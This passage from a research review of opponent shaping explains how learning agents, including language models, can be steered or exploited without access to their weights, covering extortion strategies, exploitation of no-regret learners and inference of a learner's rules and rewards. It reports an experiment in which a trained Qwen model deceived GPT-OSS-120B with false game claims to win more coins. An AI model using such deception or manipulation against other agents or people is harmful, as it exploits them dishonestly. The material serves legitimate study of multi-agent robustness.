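In their main method, the network learns to predict the next move, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, including the co-player's reactions, and then chooses action a after history x with probability

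π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

Here p(a | x) is the network's prediction of what the agent will do, Q(x, a) is the average reward in the simulations that begin with a, and β is 0.01. If cooperating averages 10 points more than defecting in the simulations, the odds of cooperating rise by only about 10%. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games, so these small shifts build up over 30 phases of training.

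They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The frozen agent still adapted during each game, and this adaptation led it to cooperate on unequal terms. Its adaptation started from the same point in every game, so the new agent could practise against exactly the same learner as often as it needed.

The size of the gain depended on the training method. With the method above, the new agent earned about 0.9 points per round, which was more than the frozen agent earned but slightly less than the 1 point each player gets from full cooperation. When both agents were trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm instead, the new agent earned about 1.25 points. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen agent was easier to exploit in that case, or that the new agent found a better strategy. The new agent behaved irregularly, which suggests that it had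 found weaknesses specific to that opponent.

Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more within a game, and weight updates then reinforced this cooperation. But with the standard algorithm, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

### What happened when agents knew their co-players

The whole sequence can also happen in a single training run. Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games against each other and half against co-players with random probabilities, again without labels. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on.

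The researchers then repeated the training with one change, giving the agent a description of its co-player at the start of each game. For a co-player with fixed probabilities, the description was the full list of those probabilities. For another learning agent, it was a row of zeros, which identified the co-player as a learner but revealed nothing about its weights. These agents fell into mutual defection. Agents that never played against the random co-players did too.

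An agent that knows its co-player's policy can choose the best response in the first round, so it doesn't need to watch and adapt. Because it doesn't adapt, another agent can't extort it, and the two learners reach the same outcome that naive learners usually do.

This complicates the case for secrecy. The agent became open to extortion because it had to infer its co-players' hidden policies, so hiding one player's parameters made the other easier to shape. When both players were in this position, they cooperated, which was better for both than mutual defection. But the experiment did not test whether a learner is safer if it hides its own weights, because no agent saw another learner's weights. It also changed two things at once, revealing the fixed co-players' probabilities and marking which co-players were learners.

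### Larger models and free-text messages

Some work has used larger models and games played in ordinary language. Wang (2026) used self-play to train language models of several sizes in two word games, one cooperative and one competitive. The training method accounts for a model's influence on its counterpart. The models became better at strategic reasoning, including in unfamiliar games, but that is different from steering how another model learns.

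*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* comes closer to testing for exploitation. In one of its games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins over several rounds. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The hands and claims become public after the round, so an agent can punish a lie later.

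The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more than the larger one, and the gap kept growing. In some rounds, Qwen told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock and that Qwen should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, which the researchers could use only through OpenAI's API, showed similar exploitation.

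An attacker can therefore learn to exploit a larger language model through moves and messages, without reading its weights. It is less clear that this is shaping, because a false claim about scissors can work within a single round, and the experiment did not measure how much of the gain came from changing the larger model's responses over several rounds.

Another experiment in the same work provides better evidence of shaping through weights. The researchers trained a Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, froze it, and then trained a new model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two ordinary learners in this game both become greedy and earn 27.5 points per round each, while fully cooperative agents earn about 50. Against the frozen model, the new model learned to cooperate, because the frozen model answered greedy claims with greedy claims and cooperated again when its partner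 did.

The frozen model's only inputs were its own hand, the messages and the game's public information. Its own training had required its co-players' advantages, but it did not need the new learner's rewards or weights to influence the policy that learner acquired. The Good Shepherd uses the same approach, in which a fixed policy steers a learner by changing which actions earn reward. Here it was applied to a larger model and a game with free-text messages.

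The training sometimes failed. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. With the same prompt and settings, all three runs using another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps, and the model began to produce malformed answers.

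## Why can a learner be steered by someone who cannot see inside it?

The shapers described so far found their strategies through practice. Their results show that an outsider can steer a learner without reading its parameters, but not why. One reason is that some strategies work on any co-player that pursues its own reward. Other players can also predict a learner's long-run behavior from its performance guarantee, and infer a lot about its learning rule and rewards from how its play changes.

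### A strategy that links the two players' scores

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce extortion whatever the other player does. Their payoffs were the ones that Lee and colleagues later used, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The extortioner picks a factor, for example 3, and plays so that the long-run averages satisfy

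extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (learner's average − 1)

The extortioner gets three quarters of whatever the two players earn above the value of mutual defection. The table gives one strategy that has this effect.

| Last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 3 | 3 |
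| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The "change" column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and subtracts the extortioner's last move from its probability of cooperating next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall for ever. But each entry in the column is also 1/26 of

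(extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1)

In the second row, for example, this is −1 − 3 × 4 = −13. So this quantity must average zero as well, which gives the relation between the two averages. Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants and call strategies of this kind zero-determinant strategies. The argument holds however the learner plays. Press and Dyson also prove that a learner can't escape the relation by changing its strategy quickly.

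If the learner always cooperates, the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. Both players therefore cooperate in 7/11 of rounds, and only the learner cooperates in the other 4/11. The extortioner averages 41/11 (about 3.73) per round and the learner 21/11 (about 1.91).

Other zero-determinant strategies fix the co-player's average score. A player that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, in the table's order, holds its co-player to an average of exactly 2. A co-player that always cooperates gets 3 in two thirds of rounds and 0 in the rest, while one that always defects gets 5 in a quarter of rounds and 1 in the rest. Press and Dyson point out that a player could slowly switch between such strategies to reward any pattern it chooses in its co-player's last thousand moves. A learner that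 follows its rewards would then learn that pattern.

### Why a learner gives in

A learner facing the factor-3 extortioner can raise its own average only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much. Its best possible average is 1.91, which it gets by always cooperating.

Small improvements in its own payoff lead the learner towards cooperating with the extortioner. Suppose the learner always defects, so that both players get 1 per round, and then cooperates once. It gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. With probability 7/26 the extortioner responds by cooperating, for two rounds on average. The learner, which has gone back to defecting, gets 5 instead of 1 in each of those rounds. The average gain is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points, so cooperating once leaves the learner about 1.15 points better off overall. A learner that adjusts its policy to increase its own payoff will therefore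 start to cooperate more often after mutual defection.

Press and Dyson did not prove that the climb always continues to full cooperation, but they found no exception in their simulations. In one set, an extortioner with a factor of 5 played against ten learners that could change some parts of their strategy more easily than others. All ten ended up cooperating fully, with the extortioner scoring 3.94 and the learner 1.59.

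Chen and Zinger later supplied a proof, and *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) summarises it. If the learner follows any smooth path along which its payoff keeps rising, and stops only when no small change would raise it further, it reaches its highest possible payoff. The proof assumes that the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual defection and less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Here the sum is 5, between the limits of 2 and 6. The four payoff scales compared at the start also meet the condition.

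The extortioner needs to know both players' payoffs, which appear in the formula for its strategy, and the outcome of the last round. It does not need the learner's parameters, learning rule, step size or starting policy. Press and Dyson say that the extortioner can leave the strategy running unattended, since it never changes.

### When extortion fails

A learner can refuse to cooperate on these terms. Press and Dyson compare such a refusal to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the learner goes back to constant defection, it loses 0.91 points per round and the extortioner loses 2.73.

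The learner can also refuse with a smaller loss. If it keeps its own average at 5/3, the extortioner averages exactly 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. If the learner's average falls below 5/3, the extortioner does worse than it would by playing fair. Getting down to 5/3 means giving up only about 0.24 points per round. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which do not give in to extortion, can promote fairness and cooperation. But refusal helps only if the extortioner responds by changing its strategy. Otherwise, the learner just loses points.

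People do give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since a player has little reason to hold out against a program that will not change its terms.

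Extortioners do badly against each other. If each one's payoff must exceed 1 by three times as much as the other's, both must earn exactly 1. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) finds that extortion does not succeed in evolving populations unless they are very small, because it is vulnerable to strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. This doesn't protect a single learner facing a single extortioner.

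A learner may also fail to reach full cooperation because it gets stuck on the way. Mirani and McAvoy tested gradient learners in a game where a player gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. In this game, a learner that first tries cooperating after mutual defection loses more than it gains back. They ran learners from 100 random starting points against each of 100 zero-determinant strategies. Against every strategy, some learners ended in mutual defection, about 15% on average.

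Learners can also get stuck under the standard payoffs if the other player's strategy does not fix an exact linear relation between the scores. Against one such strategy, about 61% of learners settled on constant defection and averaged 1.06, when cooperating would have earned them 2.57. The other player averaged 0.99 instead of 3.29. Only a minority of the 1,000 random strategies Mirani and McAvoy drew had more than one possible end point, but a shaper whose strategy is only roughly extortionate cannot be sure of the result.

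Extortion also can't explain the most one-sided results, in which DUOS and ShapeLLM held learners below the payoff that constant defection would have guaranteed them. A learner that has found its best response to a fixed strategy, such as extortion, never gets less than that payoff. Both shapers instead changed their behaviour as the learner changed.

### A performance guarantee tells others what to expect

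A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. Many learning algorithms are no-regret, which means their average regret per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero, whatever the other player does.

The guarantee is meant to assure the learner's owner of good performance, but anyone else who knows of it can use it to predict what the learner will do. If the other player repeats the same strategy, the learner must eventually choose its best response in nearly every round, because otherwise its regret would keep growing.

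Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, turn this into a general result about a player they call the optimiser. The optimiser's Stackelberg value, V, is the most it could earn per round by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond optimally. They prove that against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can earn at least

(V − ε)T − o(T)

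over T rounds. Here ε is a loss per round that the optimiser can make as small as it likes, and o(T) stands for a loss that becomes negligible compared with T as the game goes on.

In the version of Chicken that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, for example, if the optimiser always goes straight, the learner gets 1 by swerving and loses 5 in a crash, so it does 6 points worse each time it fails to swerve. Suppose the learner's algorithm guarantees a total regret of at most 600 over 10,000 rounds. The learner can then fail to swerve in at most 100 rounds, and the optimiser averages at least 2.92, close to its Stackelberg value of 3.

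In some games the best commitment leaves the learner indifferent between two actions, and the learner might choose the one that is worse for the optimiser. Deng and colleagues have the optimiser mix in a little of another strategy, so that the action it wants becomes the learner's best response by a fixed margin. The number of rounds in which the learner plays any other action is at most its total regret divided by that margin. This step assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

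The optimiser needs to know both players' payoffs to work out how the learner will respond to each possible commitment. It does not need to know the learning algorithm or watch the learner, since it can fix its whole strategy in advance. A learner could therefore still be steered if it hid its actions as well as its parameters. Hiding its payoffs does make steering harder, as *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves for an optimiser that knows only that the learner has no regret.

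The result also requires a single learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives a counterexample with two learners. Each gets 1 if they coordinate in either of two ways, but the optimiser gets 1 for the first way and 0 for the second. If the learners settle on the second, neither has any regret, and the optimiser gets 0 although its Stackelberg value is 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for several learners, based on the worst pattern of coordination they might settle into.

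### Why the guarantee gives nothing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the learner's best response to every commitment the optimiser can make. The optimiser therefore does best by defecting too, so its Stackelberg value is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. It can get this payoff without knowing anything about the learner.

This is consistent with the experiments in which shapers taught naive learners to cooperate, because those learners compare whole policies by the reward that each brings in a complete game. That reward depends on how the other player reacts. Regret in the sense above instead takes the other player's moves as given, so defecting would always have been better by at least one point in each round.

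The guarantee becomes useful if we treat each complete game as one move. Suppose the optimiser commits to the factor-3 extortion strategy for every game, and the learner chooses before each game between always cooperating and always defecting. In long games, the learner gets 1.91 per round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A learner with no regret over these two policies will therefore cooperate in nearly every game, and the optimiser will average about 3.73 per round.

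A higher factor would increase the optimiser's payoff, up to a limit. The learner can always get 1 by defecting, so it must get at least 1 under any commitment that leads it to cooperate. With these payoffs, the optimiser can therefore get at most 13/3, or about 4.33. The payoff of Press and Dyson's extortioner approaches this limit as its factor grows.

### Leading a learner through a sequence

An optimiser can sometimes beat its Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far has fallen well behind another's. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives higher probability to actions with higher total payoffs.

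In the example game, the optimiser has two actions and the learner has three. The table lists the optimiser's payoff first and uses 0.01 where the original has a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. It would prefer to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle.

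Suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first half, the learner's running totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, the total for Left drops below zero within six rounds. The total for Middle rises by one point per round, so it doesn't reach Right's total until the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the optimiser averages nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

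The learner's running totals were a record of what the optimiser had done, so the optimiser could calculate them from its own moves and the learner's payoffs without seeing them. This example is also a simple model of how a shaper can do better by changing its policy than by keeping any fixed one, as DUOS did.

Finding the best sequence can be very hard, even for an optimiser that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence in every game. The proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners, but it is a worst-case result for games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds, so it does not rule out good steering in small games like the ones above.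 For a two-player game with known payoffs, an optimiser can calculate its Stackelberg strategy efficiently.

Even with full access to the learning rule, an optimiser may therefore be unable to find the best way to steer the learner. It can obtain the Stackelberg value without that access.

### Identifying a learning rule from a few observations

Besides relying on general properties of learners, a shaper can try to work out the rule that a particular learner follows. In the matching-pennies example, the shaper could recover the co-player's step size from one observed change in how often the co-player chose heads, but only because the shaper already knew that the co-player followed the gradient.

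*Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras, 2023) describes learning as a function f that takes all players' current strategies and returns the direction and speed at which each strategy is changing. Without assuming a particular formula for f, the method looks for a polynomial that matches it at the observed points, typically only five.

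Many polynomials fit five points but are wrong elsewhere, so the researchers rule out those that no sensible learner would follow. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and no player's strategy may move in a direction that lowers its own reward, given what the others are doing. In some games, the researchers also require interchangeable players to learn in the same way.

These conditions must hold for every possible combination of strategies, and a computer can't check infinitely many combinations one by one. Sakos and colleagues avoid this by using sums of squares. The polynomial x² − 4x + 5, for example, equals (x − 2)² + 1, so it can never be negative. When a condition requires a polynomial not to be negative, the program searches for a way to write it as a sum of squares, which a standard type of optimisation can do efficiently. Allowing polynomials of higher degree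 gives better approximations.

In matching pennies, the method used five exact observations of the players' strategies and their rates of change, taken between times 0 and 0.8, to predict the strategies almost perfectly up to time 10. An established method without the game-theoretic conditions was accurate only near the observed points. With noisy observations, the recovery was again nearly perfect when the method imposed the conditions on both probabilities and rewards.

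They also tested congestion games, in which each player prefers the less crowded of two options. With ten players, the game has 252 equilibria, and the method has to predict which one the players will reach. Its lowest score across the learning rules they tested was 96.1%. They report near-perfect recovery even in a version of rock-paper-scissors where learning is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in starting strategy can lead to very different play later.

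Sakos and colleagues assume that the observer knows the game, including everyone's payoffs, and sees the exact probabilities in each player's strategy. A shaper would usually have much less information, because a real opponent sees only moves. To estimate a probability near one half with a typical error of 0.01, it would need to see about 2,500 moves, all made before the strategy changed. Five observations of a strategy could therefore require more than 12,000 moves. The rate of change is even harder to estimate. If two strategies observed 0.2 time units apart each have an error of 0.01, the estimated rate has an error of about 0.07.

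The method also assumes that the learning rule stays the same and depends only on the players' current strategies. A learner that keeps other information, such as a running average of its past gradients, violates this assumption. The experiments are good evidence that a rule leaves a recognisable pattern in behaviour, but they do not show that an opponent could identify it from a few moves.

### Recovering a learner's rewards

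An observer can also assume a learning rule and infer the learner's rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring rewards from behaviour, assumes an expert that already acts nearly optimally. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, instead infer the rewards of an agent that is still improving. They point out that a learner can reveal more than an expert does. For example, a driver learning a new circuit gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, so an observer can see how the driver responds to them.

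Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the edge of the track, and that the learner follows its gradient. Each update then has the form

θ(new) = θ + α · G · w

where θ stands for the learner's parameters, α for its step size and w for the unknown weights. The matrix G describes how a change in each parameter would change the features that the learner can expect to encounter.

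The observer sees only batches of play from successive stages of learning. It first fits a policy to each batch, just as LOLA fits a model to its opponent. It uses the differences between successive policies as estimates of the learner's updates. It then finds the step sizes and reward weights that best explain those updates, alternating between the two until the estimates converge.

The formula contains only the product of α and w, so a learner with half the step size and twice the rewards would change in exactly the same way. The observer can't tell the two learners apart, but a shaper can predict the learner's next policy without distinguishing them.

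This method doesn't require the learner's parameters or step size, but the observer must know the policy's form. Ramponi and colleagues prove that in a simplified case the error in the weights shrinks as the observer sees more play. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also recovers rewards from states and actions alone, but assumes the observer knows the learning rate.

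Zhang and colleagues let the optimiser choose its moves to reveal the information it needs. In one case, the learner has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have paid better in the last round. From the direction of each shift, the optimiser can infer which action is better for the learner against the strategy the optimiser has just used. In the Chicken game above, the learner prefers to swerve when the optimiser goes straight more than one time in seven. An optimiser that does not know this can go straight with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and watch for the learner to start shifting the other way. Each further test halves the remaining range, so ten tests locate the threshold to within about 0.001.

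In their other case, the learner can have more actions and follows a known update formula with known step sizes. The optimiser tries each of its own actions many times and infers the learner's payoffs from the resulting updates. If the learner adds random noise to conceal its updates, the optimiser can average the noise away. It recovers the payoffs closely enough to predict the learner's best response to any strategy, which lets it secure its Stackelberg value. Like Sakos and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer sees the learner's probabilities.

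An observer that can pay the players needs even less information about how they learn. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers such an observer, a principal that can send the players signals and add payments to their rewards. If a learner keeps choosing one action when the principal offers 0.4 points for the other, but switches when it offers 0.6, then the learner values the first action between 0.4 and 0.6 points more than the second. This works with any learner whose regret vanishes under each signal, even one that did not know its own payoffs at the start.

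An observer that only watches a learner finds out much less than one that can intervene. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees a no-regret learner's actions but not its rewards. The observer can identify good actions by assuming at each step that the learner's previous action was the best one. Its total loss is then at most one point more than the learner's. But no method can recover the size of the rewards from every such learner, because a learner that has settled on one action behaves the same whether it values the alternative almost as highly or not at all.

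Learners that keep some randomness in their choices reveal more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner that comes to choose actions by the kind of exponential rule that LOQA assumes, so how often it picks each action reflects how much that action is worth to it. They prove that an observer can recover the rewards from the learner's average behaviour if it knows their sum.

A shaper needs information about both the learner's current favourite action and how that favourite would change if the shaper behaved differently. Unlike a passive observer, it can get this information by varying what the learner experiences, because it is part of the learner's environment.

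### Why a learner cannot hide its responses

All these methods depend on a learner acting differently after different experiences, which it must do to benefit from them. The other player supplies many of those experiences and usually sees the actions that follow. Keeping the parameters secret hides how the learner stores what it has learned, but not how its behaviour changes.

Sometimes the other player can steer a learner without observing the learner's moves. The optimiser of Deng and colleagues can fix its moves in advance, and Press and Dyson's extortioner needs to remember only the last round. Both rely on the learner's search for reward to produce the intended behaviour.

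A learner could make itself impossible to steer by ignoring what the other player does, but it would then lose the gains from adapting. Against the factor-3 extortioner, a player that always defects gets 1 per round, while one that learns to cooperate gets 1.91.

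## What does a black-box shaper still need, and can that be withheld?

A shaper that can't read a learner's parameters still needs practice against similar learners. It also benefits from knowing the learner's rewards and from facing a learning rule like those it trained against. A learner might therefore protect itself by limiting that practice, hiding its rewards, or using an unfamiliar learning rule. Even if the learner does none of these, the shaper still has to find a good plan among a vast number of possible ones.

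### How much practice a shaper needs

By Khan and colleagues' figures, SHAPER trained on the prisoner's dilemma for at least five million trials, during which its co-players updated 500 million times in total. A deployed product that updated once a day would take about 1.4 million years to update that many times.

Lee and colleagues report how many trials two shapers used when trained to cooperate with others of their own kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS used about 2.8 million and DUOS used 256,000. In the Coin Game, M-FOS used only about 900, but each trial had 16 updates, so a product that updated daily would still need about 39 years to supply them.

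A rival could hardly get this much practice from one deployed learner, but it could practise on simulated ones instead. In most of the experiments, the shapers practised on simulated learners that followed a standard algorithm, and then exploited new learners of the same kind. A rival that guesses that a product learns by PPO can run PPO on its own computers. To withhold practice, the product's developer would have to restrict access to the learner and also use a learning rule that others can't reproduce.

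### A bound on the practice required

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) calculated how much more practice a shaper needs as the game gets larger. They analysed R-FOS, a simplified M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. R-FOS treats every combination of situation and choice as if it gives the highest possible reward until it has tried that combination a set number of times. It therefore tries nearly every combination, so its training time depends on how many there are.

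For a shaper that sees only past play, they prove that the number of steps on which R-FOS does noticeably worse than the best policy is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(|S||A|)^(2nh) · (2√(|S||A|)/λ + 1)^(|S||A|) / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

Here |S| is the number of situations in the game, |A| the number of actions, n the number of players and h the number of past rounds the shaper uses. λ is the spacing of the table's grid, ε the tolerated shortfall and γ the discount on later rewards. A coarse grid also adds a fixed error that more practice doesn't remove.

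In matching pennies, |S||A| = 2 and n = 2, so the first factor is 16^h, and each extra remembered round should make training 16 times longer. Fung and colleagues tested this with memories of two, three and four rounds, running each three times. They report that training time grew roughly as predicted. To make the test feasible, they had the shaper choose only heads or tails for each game, not a whole policy.

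The version of the shaper that reads both players' policies could not be run, even in matching pennies, because its table did not fit in memory. With a grid spacing of 0.1, the paper's formulas allow up to about 2.4 billion entries. Extra information about the learner's parameters makes this kind of table-based shaper harder to train, because the table needs an entry for every combination of policies.

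The bound is weak evidence that the amount of practice a shaper needs will protect a learner. It gives a sufficient amount of practice, but the shaper may need far less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where |S||A| = 10, the bound's first factor is 10⁸⁰ for a memory of 20 rounds. M-FOS-H takes exactly 20 rounds of play as input and learned to exploit the naive learner with a tiny fraction of that practice. A neural network can treat similar situations alike, while R-FOS has to learn about each one separately.

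### Practising on a copy

A rival that doesn't know the learning rule can try to build a copy of the learner from records of the learner's behaviour. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with people, whose parameters and learning rules are both hidden.

They worked in three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a small recurrent network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
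2. Freeze that network and train an adversary against it by reinforcement learning.
3. Use the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network follows each person's choices and gives the adversary a running estimate of what that person has learned.

The second step took hundreds of thousands of training iterations, which the researchers considered infeasible with people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each trial. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but tried to make people prefer one of them. In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible.

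The third task comes closest to opponent shaping. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, while another tried to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People used to train the copy | New people tested | Result |
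|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square on 70% of trials |
| Common and rare shapes | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investment | 232 | 209 with the selfish version, 155 with the fair one | The selfish version earned more than a partner that repaid at random, and the fair version left a smaller gap in earnings |

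All these differences were statistically significant. In the first task, the adversary tended to put the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose that square, so people rarely saw them. In the third task, the selfish version made large repayments at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. M-FOS and COALA-PG also encouraged cooperation before exploiting it.

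The adversary in the second task did not see how people responded. It used the copy to work out a good order in advance. Hiding a learner's actions during the encounter therefore does not fully protect it from a shaper that has practised on a copy. The effect was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the first task with simulated Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. They built a copy from the behaviour of 1,000 of these learners, without using their learning rule. An adversary trained on the copy got actual Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, about as often as a strategy that earlier researchers had designed using the known rule.

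This is good evidence that a copy can replace the real learner, but the conditions were favourable. The adversaries in the first two tasks directly controlled the rewards or the order of events, which a co-player usually can't do. The researchers also had records of hundreds of people who learn in broadly similar ways, whereas a rival facing a single product with an unusual learning rule might have only that product's behaviour to work from. A copy fitted to ordinary play may also be wrong about situations that arise only when someone steers the learner. In the first task, the adversary did better against the copy (76.4%) than against people.

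### Hiding what the learner wants

A learner can protect itself by hiding its rewards. An optimiser that knows both players' payoffs can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove that no optimiser can do this in every game if all it knows is its own payoffs and that the learner has no regret.

The proof uses two learners that the optimiser can't tell apart. The table sets a small constant in the proof to 0.1. The optimiser plays Top or Bottom, and the learner plays Left or Right.

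| Outcome | Optimiser's payoff | Learner X's payoff | Learner Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Learner X always does better by playing Right, so the optimiser's best commitment is Bottom, which earns it 0.1 per round. Learner Y prefers Left whenever the optimiser plays Top more than half the time. The optimiser should therefore play Top slightly more than half the time against Y, which would earn it nearly 0.5 per round.

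Now suppose Y plays Right in every round, just as X would. An optimiser can't do well against X if it plays Top often, because each round of Top lowers its payoff by 0.1. If it tries Top in 400 of 10,000 rounds, Y collects 9,600 points by playing Right. Left would have earned Y only 400, so Y has no regret. Y averages 0.96 per round instead of the roughly 0.5 it would have got if the optimiser had steered it. The optimiser averages 0.096.

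Y also needs a safeguard in case the optimiser plays Top much more often. Y tracks how much the optimiser has given up by playing Top, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the total passes a threshold. The threshold is high enough that an optimiser that does well against X will rarely reach it, but low enough to keep Y's regret small. Setting the threshold requires knowing how much loss the optimiser's algorithm allows.

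The theorem therefore shows that for every optimiser, there is some no-regret learner that it fails to steer in one of these games, but not that any one learner is safe from every optimiser. Hiding the payoffs is also not enough if Y's behaviour reveals them. An ordinary learner that moved to Left during a long run of Top would reveal the difference.

Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier result that an optimiser can learn to steer a learner with no adaptive regret, even without knowing the learner's payoffs. Such a learner has low regret over every stretch of the game, not only over the game as a whole. In the example, if the 400 rounds of Top came in a row, Y would lose 400 points over that stretch by staying with Right. A learner that adapts quickly enough to avoid such losses reveals its preferences.

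Zhang and colleagues also show that an optimiser can steer the two narrower kinds of learner described earlier, those that have two actions and always shift towards the better one, and those that follow a known formula with known step sizes. It spends a vanishing share of the game working out the learner's preferences, then commits to a strategy with a small safety margin in case its estimates are slightly wrong.

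The shaper doesn't need the learner's exact payoffs. The learner's best responses stay the same if all its payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, or if an amount that depends only on the optimiser's action is added to them. Hiding the multiplier or the added amount therefore doesn't help the learner against this method.

If a learner of the second kind adds noise to its updates, doubling the noise only quadruples the number of observations the optimiser needs. For a learner whose regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, the optimiser's total shortfall grows at most like T^(3/4), with or without noise of a fixed size, so the average shortfall per round still shrinks towards zero.

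There is less evidence about hidden payoffs for shapers that learn by practice. Lee and colleagues took a DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma and used it in other games, where it earned less than a rule trained on the game being played. It averaged 1.81 instead of 2.11 in Chicken, and earned 0.25 points less per round in the stag hunt. So wrong expectations about payoffs may reduce a shaper's earnings, but DUOS's own payoffs changed as well, and the rule had access to those. A better test would change only the learner's payoffs.

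### Randomising the learning rule

A learner could also choose its learning rule at random and keep the choice secret. There seems to be no direct test of this, so the argument here is inferred from how shapers train.

A shaper that knows the possible rules can practise against all of them. Suppose the learner uses rule i with probability wᵢ, and let Vᵢ(s) be what the shaper earns against that rule with strategy s. If the shaper has to choose one strategy without knowing the rule, the most it can earn on average is

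maxₛ Σ wᵢVᵢ(s), which is at most Σ wᵢ maxₛ Vᵢ(s)

The right-hand side is what the shaper would earn if it knew the rule each time. Randomising protects the learner only by the difference between the two sides, which is zero if one strategy is best against every rule.

In the earlier matching-pennies example, the co-player showed heads 60% of the time. Suppose the shaper chooses how often to show heads, the co-player then takes one learning step, and only the reward after that step counts. The co-player's step size is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02.

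| What the shaper knows | Best share of heads | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
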